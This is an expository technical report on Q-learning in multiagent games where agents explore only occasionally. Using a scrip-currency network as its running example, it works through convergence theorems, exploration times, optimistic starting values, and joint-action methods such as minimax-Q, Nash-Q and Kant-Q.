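# Q-learning with rare exploration in multiagent games with state

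## Q-learning, exploration and games with state

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method for learning which action is best in each situation. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and it became one of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner sees no examples of correct behaviour and receives only a numerical reward after each action. The learner, or agent, needs no prior description of its environment. It keeps a table with one estimate for every combination of situation and action, and updates a single entry after each action.

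The original theory of Q-learning covers one agent in an environment whose rules never change. But designers of computer networks and online markets often deal with many agents that learn at the same time and experiment only occasionally, because experimenting costs the agents money.

### States, rewards and Q-values

In a scrip system, members of a network pay one another for services in an internal currency. In this example, an agent earns one unit for providing a service and pays one unit to receive one. It holds between 0 and 9 units and chooses in each round whether to offer its services. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011) simulated a scrip system in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*. The example uses their payoffs of 1 for receiving a service and −0.05 for providing one.

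The agent's holding is its state, and its actions are offering and not offering. A state-action pair is a state and an action available in it, so ten states and two actions give 20 pairs. The agent's reward for the current round is 1 if it received a service, −0.05 if it provided one, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. If the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, through fixed probabilities, the agent faces a Markov decision process, the standard model for a single learner.

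Later rewards count for less. A reward one round away is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, a reward two rounds away by γ², and so on. Kash and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their scrip simulations, so a reward seven rounds away counts for a little under half as much as an immediate one. The number of rounds ahead that matter is roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

Discounting also makes the right action depend on the state. Suppose an agent makes a request every fourth round and gets a benefit of 1 when it is served. If it has no money, it can spend a newly earned unit at its next request, so the unit is worth at least 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is more than the 0.05 it loses by working. If it already holds eight units, it spends those first and gets to the new one after about 36 rounds. The benefit is then worth only 0.9³⁶, or about 0.02, so the work isn't worth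 doing. A sensible policy in this system therefore offers to work when the agent has little money and stops offering above some threshold.

The Q-value of a state-action pair is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally ever after. The list of all the estimates is the Q-table. Whoever has the correct table has an optimal policy as well, since it is enough to look up the current state and take the action with the larger number. The correct values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

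Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average, over possible next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, b)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r(s, a) is the expected reward, and b ranges over the actions available in the next state. Someone who knew the probabilities of the next states could solve this equation directly, but the agent does not know them.

### One update, with numbers

Q-learning puts a single observed next state in place of the average. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the rule in this form. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent sets

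new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × largest Q(s′, b)]

and leaves every other entry alone. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how far one observation can move the estimate.

Suppose the agent holds 3 units, and its table has 2.00 for offering and 2.10 for not offering. It offers anyway, a customer picks it, and it provides the service. The reward is −0.05 and the new state is 4 units, where the table has 2.30 for offering and 2.40 for not offering. The larger value is 2.40, so the bracket is −0.05 + 0.9 × 2.40 = 2.11. With α = 0.1, the new entry for offering at 3 units is 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 2.11 = 2.011.

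The entry has moved by about a hundredth. The step is deliberately small because the observation depended on luck (the customer might have picked someone else) and the 2.40 was itself only an estimate. Learning therefore takes many visits. At α = 0.1 the initial guess keeps a weight of 0.9 after one visit to the pair and 0.81 after two, and its weight drops below 0.1 only after 22. A larger α reduces that weight faster but makes the entry depend more on the last few observations. Changes also spread slowly through the table. If the estimated value of holding 5 units rises, the entries for 4 units improve only when the agent next moves from 4 to 5, and those for 3 units only after that.

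### Learning about one policy while following another

In the worked update, the agent used 2.40, the highest estimated value of any action at 4 units, and would have done so whichever action it took there. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the optimal policy from experience the agent gathers while following another policy. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy the agent is following. The closest on-policy relative of Q-learning is SARSA. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) explains that SARSA updates with the action the agent actually takes next. If the agent at 4 units went on to offer, SARSA would use 2.30, and the new entry would be 2.002.

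(The vocabulary is not uniform. Nanda and Chen themselves write of "on-policy" Q-learning when the agent gathers its data with a policy that it keeps adjusting to its latest estimates, although the update is still the off-policy one above.)

Because Q-learning is off-policy, the agent can learn a good policy while following a mediocre one. Watkins and Dayan note that the experiences need not even form a continuous sequence, so a learner could in principle work from shuffled records. Their convergence theorem still requires that each action be tried in each state infinitely often, and they add that, under the theorem's conditions, no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy with less.

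Two networks could be identical except that in one of them an offer made at 9 units brings a large bonus. An agent that never offers at 9 units has the same experiences in both, so it cannot learn from them which network it is in. The missing information can also distort other entries. If the untested entry starts out far too high, it is the "largest Q" whenever the agent arrives at 9 units, and the error spreads to the entries for 8 units and then to those for lower levels.

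How hard it is to observe every state-action pair depends on where the data come from. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a learner that can query a simulator about any pair from an agent that must collect its data by acting. With a simulator, exploration is no longer a problem. An agent in a running network must earn 9 units of money before it can observe what happens at that level.

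### Exploration

The usual remedy is to add some randomness. In each round the agent takes its usual action, the one its current policy prescribes, with probability 1 − ε, and a different one with probability ε, called the exploration probability. In the running example ε is 0.05, a value that Kash and colleagues also used in several of their simulations. On average, then, in five rounds out of 100 the agent offers where it would normally have declined, or the reverse. Some authors, including Nanda and Chen, instead define ε as the probability of choosing at random from all actions, including the usual one. Under that definition, with two actions, an agent that otherwise always takes its usual action would need an ε of 0.10 to depart from it in 5 per cent of rounds.

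An agent with a good policy loses reward, on average, each time it explores by departing from that policy, but it cannot find out whether the policy is good without doing so. Chen and colleagues treat this trade-off as central to learning from live interaction. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 would give the agent ten times as many trials of its unusual actions for the same time spent in each state, but it would then take an apparently wrong action in half of all rounds.

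A standard classroom example shows how the two aims can conflict. A simulated walker has to cross a grid, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the correct values for the shortest route, but the walker keeps falling off when it follows that route because some of its steps are random. SARSA takes those random steps into account, settles on a longer path away from the edge, and collects more reward than Q-learning while exploration continues.

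The agent could reduce ε as its estimates improve, or base its behaviour on its latest Q-table. Nanda and Chen analysed a version of this and found the same trade-off. An agent that acts on its improving estimates explores less well than one that gathers data with a fixed exploratory policy, but its behaviour approaches the optimal policy while it learns.

### When the environment contains other agents

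The chance that a customer picks the agent depends on how many other members of the network are offering, which depends in turn on how much money they hold. So far, this report has treated that chance as a fixed property of the environment. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman objected that the theory of Markov decision processes assumes a stationary environment and so excludes other agents that adapt.

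Littman proposed using the stochastic game, or Markov game, as the model instead. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions. In each round, all the agents act at once. Their actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward, which may depend on all the agents' actions. A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one agent.

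In the scrip system, "state" can mean two things. An agent's local state is the amount of money it holds, which takes one of ten values. The joint state is the list of all the agents' local states. For 100 agents there are 10¹⁰⁰ such lists, and although a fixed money supply rules out many of them, far too many remain to store in a table. An agent in a large network would not observe the joint state anyway, only its own holdings, actions and payoffs. If it runs Q-learning on those alone and treats the other agents as part of the environment, it is an independent learner, and its table has 20 entries however large the network grows.

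"The optimal policy" also needs a new meaning when other agents are present, because a policy that does well against one set of opponents may do badly against another. A best reply is a policy that maximises an agent's payoff given what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best reply to the others' policies, so no agent gains by changing alone. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser condition that lets agents coordinate their actions through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. It requires only that no agent would do better by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and act independently. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true in general. According to Chen and colleagues, the looser condition is of practical interest because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general when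 one agent's gain need not be another's loss, whereas efficient methods often exist for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Two obstacles

In the network, the independent learner with its 20-entry table and ε = 0.05 faces the two difficulties that Kash and colleagues describe for games with state.

The agent visits half of its 20 state-action pairs too rarely. Each of these ten pairs combines a state with the action the agent does not usually take there, so the agent tries it only when exploring. Even if the agent spent a tenth of its time at each level of wealth, each of these pairs would come up in 0.1 × 0.05 of all rounds, or once in 200, and a hundred visits would take about 20,000 rounds. In practice, the agent spends more time at some levels than others. An agent that stops offering at 7 units can reach 9 only if it explores and a customer accepts, more than once, before it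 spends the money again. If it is at 9 units in one round out of a hundred, the unusual action there comes up once in 2,000 rounds, and a hundred visits take 200,000.

The other problem is that an agent's payoffs depend on the states and actions of other agents. In a round when another agent wants a service, the agent with 3 units currently estimates that getting the job is worth 2.11 and being passed over is worth 0.9 × 2.10 = 1.89, a difference of 0.22. If four others are offering and the customer picks at random, the agent has a one-in-five chance of getting the job, so offering is worth 0.044 more than staying out. If nineteen others are offering, the advantage is 0.011. If the customer has run out of money, it is zero. All these rounds update the same table entry, because the agent's own state and action are the same in each.

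Freezing everyone else's policy would not solve this, since the others' holdings would still change from round to round, and the agent sees none of them. If the others are learning too, their policies also change. The first obstacle makes the second worse, because when a hundred visits to a pair take 200,000 rounds, the agent combines observations from a network that may have changed a good deal between the first visit and the last.

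## Convergence in the limit and the time random exploration takes, 1989 to 1996

The earliest proofs about Q-learning show that a single agent converges to the correct Q-table if it never stops returning to every state-action pair, but they give no bound on how long this takes. For an agent that explores rarely, even visiting every pair once can take from a few hundred rounds to many millions, depending on how the states are connected.

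### The convergence theorem

Watkins gave the first argument in a doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The abstract mentions a proof, but on a web page titled *PhD Thesis* Watkins later described it as a sketch of one. Watkins and Dayan supplied the details in 1992. Their theorem concerns one agent with a look-up table in a Markov decision process whose rewards stay within fixed limits. It also needs a condition on the learning rates. Write α₁ for the rate the agent uses at its first visit to a pair, α₂ for the rate at its second visit, and so on. All the rates are below 1, and for every pair

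α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Then, with probability 1, every entry approaches the correct Q-value as the number of rounds grows without limit. ("With probability 1" allows for freak runs of luck, such as a fair coin that never lands heads, whose total probability is zero.)

The first sum can be infinite only if the agent visits the pair infinitely often, since finitely many rates below 1 have a finite sum. Requiring an infinite sum also rules out rates that shrink too fast. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum stays below 0.65, and the agent's initial guess keeps more than half of its weight however often the agent visits the pair.

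The second condition requires the rates to shrink eventually. The constant rate of 0.1 in the running example violates it, because each visit adds another 0.01 to the sum. If the observations for a pair scatter around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 1, the entry never settles, and its long-run standard deviation around that mean is about 0.23. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions and make the entry a plain average of the initial guess and all the observations so far.

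A plain average gives the first observation as much weight as the latest, which is a drawback when other agents are learning too. A constant learning rate gradually reduces the weight of old observations, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### The proof and the missing time

Watkins and Dayan prove the theorem with an imaginary card game. After each round, the agent writes its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate on a card and puts it on top of a deck. The bottom card holds the initial table of estimates. A player in some state picks an action and discards cards from the top until one shows that state and action. The player then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on the card. If it lands heads, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with the cards below; otherwise, the player discards the card and looks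 for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate, and the game ends.

The agent's Q-table entries are exactly the optimal values of this game, because the coin reproduces the weights α and 1 − α in the update rule. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment. The first sum makes it almost certain that the player finds a card to replay before reaching the bottom, and the second lets lucky and unlucky cards average out. The game's optimal values therefore approach the correct Q-values, and so do the table entries.

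The argument requires a deck tall enough for a player to make many moves from the top without reaching the oldest cards. Watkins and Dayan show that such a height exists, but they do not calculate the height or the number of rounds an agent needs to build such a deck.

Their condition on visits can also be met with very little exploration. *Efficient Exploration*, lecture notes from the Technion, describes a schedule in which the exploration probability in a state is c divided by the number of earlier visits to that state, with c between 0 and 1. An agent that keeps returning to the state still tries every action there infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that, with c = 0.5, the agent departs from its usual action only about seven times in its first million visits.

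### One visit to every pair

The cover time is the number of rounds an agent takes to visit every state-action pair at least once. To calculate its average in a simple model, suppose that the agent is in each state equally often, that its state in each round is independent of its state in the round before, and that K rare pairs come up only when it explores. Each rare pair then comes up with probability ε/K per round. In the running example, which has ten rare pairs, that is once in 200 rounds, as before.

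Seeing all ten takes longer. While j pairs are still missing, a round supplies a new one with probability jε/K, so the average wait for the next is K/(jε). Adding up the waits from j = K down to j = 1 gives

expected time = (K/ε) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

For K = 10 the sum in brackets is 2.929, and the expected time is about 586 rounds. The agent waits 20 rounds on average for the first rare pair, and 200 for the last once it has seen the other nine. The ten usual pairs make almost no difference, since the agent needs only about 31 rounds on average to see all of them.

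A rule of thumb from later work on large populations estimates the time as |S||A|/ε, the number of state-action pairs divided by the exploration probability. In this example it gives 20/0.05 = 400 rounds. As the rule implies, the time doubles when ε is halved and grows at least in proportion to the number of states. But the rule includes the usual pairs, which need no exploration, and omits the sum in brackets. With ten states these two errors partly cancel. With 100 states and two actions, the formula gives about 10,400 rounds and the rule only 4,000.

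The rule is also a poor guide to when the agent can stop. After 400 rounds, the agent in the ten-state example has only about a 23 per cent chance of having seen every rare pair.

The assumption of equal frequency matters much more than any of this. If the agent spends only 0.1 per cent of its time in one of the states, the unusual action there comes up once in 20,000 rounds. The rule still gives 400 because it doesn't account for how the agent divides its time among the states. The cover time can't be shorter than the time it takes to reach the least visited state-action pair. That pair's long-run share of rounds is the smallest visit frequency, μ_min, which is 0.00005 in this example. Later bounds on learning time use either μ_min or the cover time itself.

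### When exploratory moves must come in a row

So far we have treated the share of time the agent spends in each state as fixed. But if the agent can reach a state only by exploring, that share also depends on ε. For example, in a chain of six states, the usual action might always take the agent back to the start, while the unusual action takes it one state further. To reach the last state, the agent then has to explore five times in a row.

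Let T(k) be the expected time to get k states from the start. To get one further, the agent first has to reach state k and then make one more move. With probability ε that move succeeds, and otherwise the agent begins again, so

T(k + 1) = T(k) + 1 + (1 − ε) × T(k + 1)

which gives T(k + 1) = (T(k) + 1)/ε. With T(0) = 0, the time for five moves comes to (ε⁻⁵ − 1)/(1 − ε).

| Exploratory moves in a row | Expected rounds, ε = 0.05 | Expected rounds, ε = 0.5 |
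|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 420 | 6 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 14 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 30 |
| 5 | 3,368,420 | 62 |

The rule of thumb gives 240 rounds for this chain at ε = 0.05, which is too low by a factor of about 14,000. It also underestimates the effect of ε: halving ε to 0.025 multiplies the expected time by 31, to 105 million rounds, rather than by 2. These figures cover only reaching the last state. Trying the unusual action there requires a sixth exploratory move in a row, which takes about 67 million rounds at ε = 0.05.

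The Technion notes use a chain like this one, with a reward of 1,000 at the far end. The size of the reward does not affect the search, because an agent cannot respond to a reward it has never received. Jamieson's University of Washington course slides, *Online Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example, the combination lock. At each of H stages only one of A actions is correct, and a wrong action rules out any reward until the next attempt. An agent that chooses at random needs on the order of A^H attempts to receive one reward. For a lock with four dials of ten digits each, A^H is 10,000.

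It hardly helps if the usual action moves the agent back by only one state instead of all the way to the start. At ε = 0.05, the agent still needs about 2.9 million rounds to get five states from the start, because it almost always slips back before it explores again. The scrip-system agent that stops offering at 7 units faces a similar difficulty in getting to 9.

Koenig (1997) studied both kinds of chain in a doctoral thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, and proved that a purely random search can take exponential time in them. Koenig knew of no real task that resembled either, but still recommended them for testing, since methods that perform about equally well on the usual grids and sliding-tile puzzles can differ enormously on the chains. The chains show that the number of pairs and ε are not enough to rule out exploration taking millions of rounds in a typical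 network, though they don't show that it does take that long.

### Whitehead's exponential search

The agent in the chain already had a usual action, and it happened to be a bad one. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that starts with no preference at all. It receives a reward of 1 on entering a goal state and 0 otherwise, and every entry in its Q-table starts at 0. Until it first reaches the goal, each update replaces 0 with

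(1 − α) × 0 + α × (0 + γ × 0) = 0

so the table never changes. The agent has no record of where it has been and no reason to prefer one action to another. If it breaks ties at random, it wanders at random until it stumbles on the goal.

Whitehead calculated how long random exploration takes to reach the goal in a simplified class of environments, where actions have deterministic effects and every state offers the same mix of actions that lead towards the goal, away from it or neither. If a random move that changes the distance to the goal is equally likely to increase or reduce it, the expected time grows in proportion to the greatest possible distance from the goal. If an increase is more likely, the time grows at least exponentially with that greatest distance. Even when only 55 per cent of the moves that change the distance lead away from the goal, each extra step in the greatest distance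 eventually multiplies the time by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and 50 extra steps multiply it by about 23,000.

Whitehead expected an imbalance in this direction to be common in practice. A robot that fits engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to take the next correct step. Whitehead acknowledged that real assembly tasks lack the regular structure the theorem assumes, so extending the theorem to them is a matter of judgement.

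Storing old experience does not help with this first search. Watkins and Dayan had pointed out that an agent could keep its records of past experience and learn from them repeatedly, though it would then rely more heavily on the particular sample it drew. But as Koenig notes, replaying records that contain only zero rewards leaves every Q-value at zero.

Whitehead proposed shortening the search with help from others. In one version, a knowledgeable critic watches the agent and comments on some of its moves, so the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states. In another, agents learn from one another's experiences as if they were their own, and the search time falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the group. A hundred agents that explored the six-state chain in parallel and pooled their records would need about 34,000 rounds, compared with 3.4 million for one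 agent. But Whitehead assumed that each agent could observe the others' states, actions and rewards, which an independent learner in an anonymous network cannot do. A group without a skilled member may also need exponential time, because dividing an exponential search time by the number of agents only delays its growth.

### Penalties and optimistic starting values

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replied that the exponential time came from how Whitehead had set up the task. When actions are deterministic, ordinary Q-learning finds the goal in polynomial time if each action gives the agent a reward of −1 or if the initial Q-values are high enough. They gave a fuller analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

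Their agent does not explore at random at all. It always takes the action with the largest entry in its current state. All entries start at 0, and because nothing is left to chance the learning rate can be 1. After moving from s to s′ the agent sets

new Q(s, a) = −1 + γ × largest Q(s′, b)

An action that the agent has tried therefore has a negative entry, while an untried one still has 0 and looks better.

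On the six-state chain, with γ = 1 and ties broken in favor of the return move, the agent first tries the return move at the start, stays where it is, and lowers that entry to −1. The forward move's entry is still 0, so the agent takes it and arrives in the second state. There it tries the return move, which takes it back to the start and gets an entry of −2, the sum of −1 for the move and the start state's value of −1. The next time the agent is in the second state, it goes forward. Continuing like this, it reaches the last state after 25 moves. An agent that chose between the two moves by tossing a coin would need 62 on average. The difference is small here, but if the chain required twenty forward moves in a row, the coin-tossing agent would need about 2.1 million moves on average.

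The penalised search cannot go on for long, because each move lowers a total that has a lower limit. Let U(s) be the largest entry in state s, and let the total be the sum of all the entries minus U of the current state. When the agent moves from s to a different state s′, the entry it used changes from U(s) to −1 + U(s′) (again with γ = 1). The sum therefore changes by −1 + U(s′) − U(s), while the amount subtracted changes by U(s′) − U(s), so the total falls by 1. (Moves that leave the agent in place need a small amendment.) No entry can fall below minus the true number of moves to the goal, which is at most n when there are n states. If no two actions in a state have the same effect, the table has at most n² entries, so the search must end after a number of moves on the order of n³. In the 25-move example, the ten entries for the first five states add up to −25 at the end.

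High starting values have the same effect. Suppose the agent receives 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, as in Whitehead's tasks, but all entries for other states start at 1. With γ = 0.9, trying an action that leads to another unexplored state lowers its entry to 0.9, and later tries can lower it to 0.81 and then further. Koenig showed that this agent makes the same choices as one that receives a penalty of 1 per move, because the logarithm of such an entry is proportional to a number of moves. The cubic bound also holds for this agent.

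The starting values are the same for every action in every state outside the goal, so they contain no information about where the goal is. They only let the agent record what it has tried. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes undirected from directed exploration, a distinction that goes back to Sebastian Thrun's work of 1992. Undirected exploration picks exploratory actions at random, as the agent with ε = 0.05 does, while directed exploration uses what the agent has learned so far. Thrun had already obtained a polynomial search time by giving the agent a second table that counted its visits. Koenig and Simmons showed that the Q-table alone was enough to achieve this.

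The cubic bound is also the best possible of its kind. Koenig and Simmons, in the 1993 workshop paper *Exploration with and without a Map*, constructed an environment with n states in which any method that starts without knowing the effects of its actions can need at least (n³ − n)/6 moves, or 165 for ten states. Methods with the same worst case over all environments can differ greatly in a particular environment. The same paper describes an agent that tries new actions in the same order as Q-learning but remembers a map and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one environment with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 moves, while the agent with the map never needs more than 3,974.

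### When outcomes depend on chance

Whitehead's result and the reply are compatible because they concern different starting values and rewards. For a network like the scrip system, it matters more whether the reply still holds when outcomes depend on chance.

No agent in the scrip system can earn more than 1 per round, so with γ = 0.9 no true Q-value can exceed 10, and starting every entry at 10 is optimistic. Subtracting 1 from the reward in every round and starting every entry at 0 would have the same effect, since this lowers all the true values by 10 without changing which action is best.

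But Koenig and Simmons proved their bounds for Q-learning only where actions have deterministic effects. Koenig explains that when effects are random, the learning rate α has to be below 1, so an optimistic entry comes down slowly. If the true value is 2 and α = 0.1, an entry that starts at 10 needs 42 visits to come within 0.1 of it on average, even if the values of all the next states are already correct. Unlucky outcomes can also push an entry below its true value. An agent that always takes the action with the largest entry may then never try that action again, and so never find the mistake. Koenig notes that the traditional answer is occasional exploration, which brings back the waiting times of the earlier examples.

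Optimism remains useful in a more careful form. The methods in Jamieson's course add a bonus to the estimate for each state-action pair, and the bonus shrinks as the agent observes the pair more often. The bonus keeps the agent from abandoning a promising action after a few unlucky results.

Koenig and Simmons also assume a single agent in an environment that never changes. The effect of an optimistic starting value fades as the agent repeatedly tries an action. If the other members of the network then change their policies and the action becomes worthwhile, the old entry gives the agent no reason to try it again. The Technion notes list a form of directed exploration for changing environments, in which the agent returns to states it has not visited recently. In the scrip system, this would mean deliberately earning money that the agent would not earn under its current policy.

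## Q-learning over joint actions, since 1993

Researchers first applied Q-learning to games in two ways. An independent learner keeps the same small table it would keep alone, and its estimates go out of date when the other agents change their behaviour. A joint-action learner keeps a separate entry for each combination of actions the agents can take together. Rounds with four rivals and rounds with nineteen therefore update different entries, but the table becomes so large that the agent visits most entries far too rarely.

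### Hunters that can see each other

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) found that on tasks needing two agents, partners that took account of each other could do much better than independent learners, although they might learn slowly at first. The agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and two hunters had to be on a prey's square or next to it to catch it.

An independent hunter saw only the nearest prey and learned to head straight for it. With two prey on the grid, the hunters sometimes chased different ones and caught neither. Tan also let each hunter see its partner's position. These hunters were slower at first but eventually needed fewer steps per catch. They also did better when there was only one prey, so they had probably learned to close in on it together.

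The extra information enlarges the table. If a hunter can distinguish 25 positions of the prey, adding one partner's position gives 625 situations, and adding two more partners gives 390,625. More information also doesn't always help. When hunters could see only a short distance, telling each other what they saw slowed their training, because the hunter that had spotted the prey lost it before the other could learn to catch up.

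### Minimax-Q

In the 1994 paper that proposed stochastic games as a model for learning agents, Littman also gave a learning rule for two agents with exactly opposed interests. The rule, minimax-Q, keeps an entry Q(s, a, o) for each state s, own action a and opponent's action o. After each round the agent sets

new Q(s, a, o) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a, o) + α × [r + γ × V(s′)]

where V(s′) takes the place of the largest entry in ordinary Q-learning. V(s′) is the highest average payoff that the agent can guarantee in s′ by choosing its actions at random with suitable probabilities, whatever the opponent does.

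Suppose an attacker can go left or right and a defender can cover either side. The attacker's entries are 0 if the defender covers the side it chooses, 1 for an open left side and 0.5 for an open right side. Always choosing the same side guarantees the attacker only 0. If it goes left with probability 1/3, it averages 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 when the defender covers the left and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 when the defender covers the right, so V is 1/3. With more actions, the agent finds the probabilities by linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

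Littman tested the rule on a simple soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid, in which each player moves one square or stands still. Minimax-Q and ordinary Q-learning each trained two players for a million steps, one against an opponent that moved at random and one against a copy of the same learner. Littman then froze the four policies and measured how many of their completed games each won against a series of opponents. The last opponent was a challenger trained with Q-learning specifically against the frozen policy.

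| Learning rule and training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-built player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The ordinary Q-learners never scored against their challengers. Q-learning produces a policy with one fixed action per state, and in this game every fixed attack has a perfect defence. The 76.3 per cent result against the hand-built player came from a defence that happened to suit that opponent.

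The minimax-Q players should have broken even with any challenger, but they fell short because they had not finished learning. The players' positions and possession of the ball give 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. With five actions per player, the minimax-Q table has 760 × 5 × 5 = 19,000 entries, so a million steps allow about 53 updates per entry on average. An ordinary Q-learner has 760 × 5 = 3,800 entries and gets about 263 updates per entry.

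Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls later working out the conditions for convergence with Csaba Szepesvári. He also points to a flaw in the experiment. The opponent influences which states the learner visits, and an opponent with opposed interests has no reason to lead the learner to all of them.

### Nash-Q

In a zero-sum game, the agent knows its opponent's values because they are its own with the sign reversed, but in other games it has to estimate them. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) replaced the maximum in the update with the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the current Q-values in the next state. To find that equilibrium, the agent needs a Q-table for every agent, so it has to observe the others' rewards as well as their actions.

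A state can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose one gives the first agent 2 and the second 1, while another reverses them. If each agent assumes the equilibrium it prefers, both update with a value of 2, although no outcome gives 2 to both. Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges under restrictions that exclude many such cases. They also ran it on two grid games that violated the restrictions. It always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium Q-values but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Pairs of Nash-Q learners were still more likely than pairs of ordinary Q-learners to find the best joint path.

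### What the extra entries are worth

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, named the two kinds of learner and compared them in repeated games without states, where both agents always receive the same reward. In the simplest game, each agent has two actions, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

Over 100 trials the independent learners coordinated quickly, and the joint-action learners did only slightly better. A joint-action learner has four entries in this game, but to choose an action it must reduce them to two numbers, one for each of its own actions. It weights each entry by how often the other agent has taken the corresponding action and adds the results. If the other agent has chosen its first action in 70 per cent of rounds, the learner values its own first action at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.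 An independent learner estimates much the same number directly from its rewards.

In a second game, with three actions each, both agents get 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third. They get 2 if they both choose the second, and a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. All other combinations give 0. If the penalty is −100 and the partner is still choosing at random, the first and third actions each give (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average, while the second gives 2/3. Both agents therefore settle on the second action and get 2 per round instead of 10.

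A joint-action learner could detect this because its table contains the two entries of 10. Claus and Boutilier used those entries to direct exploration towards actions with a high best-case reward, weighted by the chance that the partner would choose the matching action. In their test, these learners reached one of the good equilibria every time. An independent learner stores only an average for each of its own actions.

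Claus and Boutilier also argued that both kinds of learner eventually reach some equilibrium in these shared-reward games if they keep trying every action but explore less and less often. They doubted that this would help much in complicated games. An agent has to try a better reply repeatedly to discover it, while the other agent keeps its action fixed, and such trials become rarer as exploration fades. If both agents explore at once, they spoil the trial, which is one reason some later methods have agents keep their policies fixed for long phases.

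### How fast the table grows

In the scrip system, two agents have four joint actions and ten agents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each of the ten agents has ten possible holdings, there are also up to 10¹⁰ joint states, so a full table would need about 10¹³ entries, compared with 20 for an independent learner.

If the agents are interchangeable, counting them instead of tracking each one reduces the number of cases. When a customer picks at random among the agents offering, only the number of offers matters, and with ten agents it has 11 possible values. Similarly, if only the number of agents at each level of wealth matters, the 10¹⁰ joint states shrink to 92,378. But a network of 100 agents, with only 101 possible numbers of offers, still has about 4.3 trillion such distributions of wealth.

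A joint-action learner must also observe the joint state and, after each round, every other agent's action, or at least how many agents took each action. An agent in an anonymous network can observe none of these.

### When several agents must explore at once

Even an agent that could store and observe everything would wait a long time for some entries. Suppose N agents explore independently, and each chooses at random among all m actions with probability ε. If an entry requires every agent to take the same action and none of them currently prefers it, a visit to the state reaches the entry with probability

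(ε/m)^N

In the running example, ε is 0.10 under this definition and m is 2, so ε/m is 0.05. One agent needs 20 visits on average, two need 400, five need 3.2 million, and ten need about 10¹³. The arithmetic is similar to that of the chain where an agent must explore several times in a row, except that here all the agents must explore in the same round.

Counting agents instead of identifying each one shrinks the table more than it shortens this delay. With ten agents, a particular group of five departs from its usual actions, while the other five do not, about once in 4.1 million visits. Some group of exactly five does so about once in 16,400 visits. But only one group contains all ten agents, so counting does not make it any less rare for all ten to depart at once.

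A central controller can avoid the delay by choosing everyone's actions. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses one for two-player games in which the rewards and possible transitions are known but the transition probabilities are not. The controller plans joint actions that lead towards combinations it has seldom seen. The number of trajectories it needs is still proportional to the number of joint actions, and inversely proportional to the chance of reaching the relevant combination that is hardest to reach.

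### Kant-Q and a shared random seed

Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, showed that agents can coordinate their exploration without a controller. Their method applies to symmetric games in which all agents observe the same state. Each agent keeps a table with entries only for the cases where all agents take the same action, so a game with eight actions needs eight entries per state, however many agents there are. After each round, the agent learns its own reward, the next state and whether all the actions matched, and it updates its table only if they did.

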